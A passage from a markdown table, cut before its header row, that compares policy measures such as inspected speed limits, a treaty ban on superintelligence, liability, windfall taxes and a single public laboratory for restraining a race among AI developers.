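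|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding speed limit with inspectors | Reward for being early | Yes | Yes, unless owners weaken it | Yes, if inspectors can catch cheats |
| Ban on superintelligence, with a treaty | The prize | Yes, if other countries join | Yes, unless owners weaken it | Yes, if inspectors can catch cheats |
| Liability for accidents | Danger to others | Partly, by making it less profitable to undercut a careful rival | Yes, up to what a company can pay | Little |
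| Tax on the winner's gains | The prize | Partly, if the loser gets a share | Yes, if it spares ordinary business | No |
| Public fund with half the shares | Who decides | Yes, if it votes for a common pace | Only if the government puts safety above its return | Partly, if its directors overrule founders |
| Single public laboratory | Number of racers | At home, but not abroad | Yes | Partly, since officials have rivals too |
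| Purpose trusts | Profit motive | No | Yes, if the company can do without investors | No |
| Unions with state regulation | The prize and unsafe work | Partly, if the rules cover every company | Yes | Partly, if staff can refuse unsafe work |
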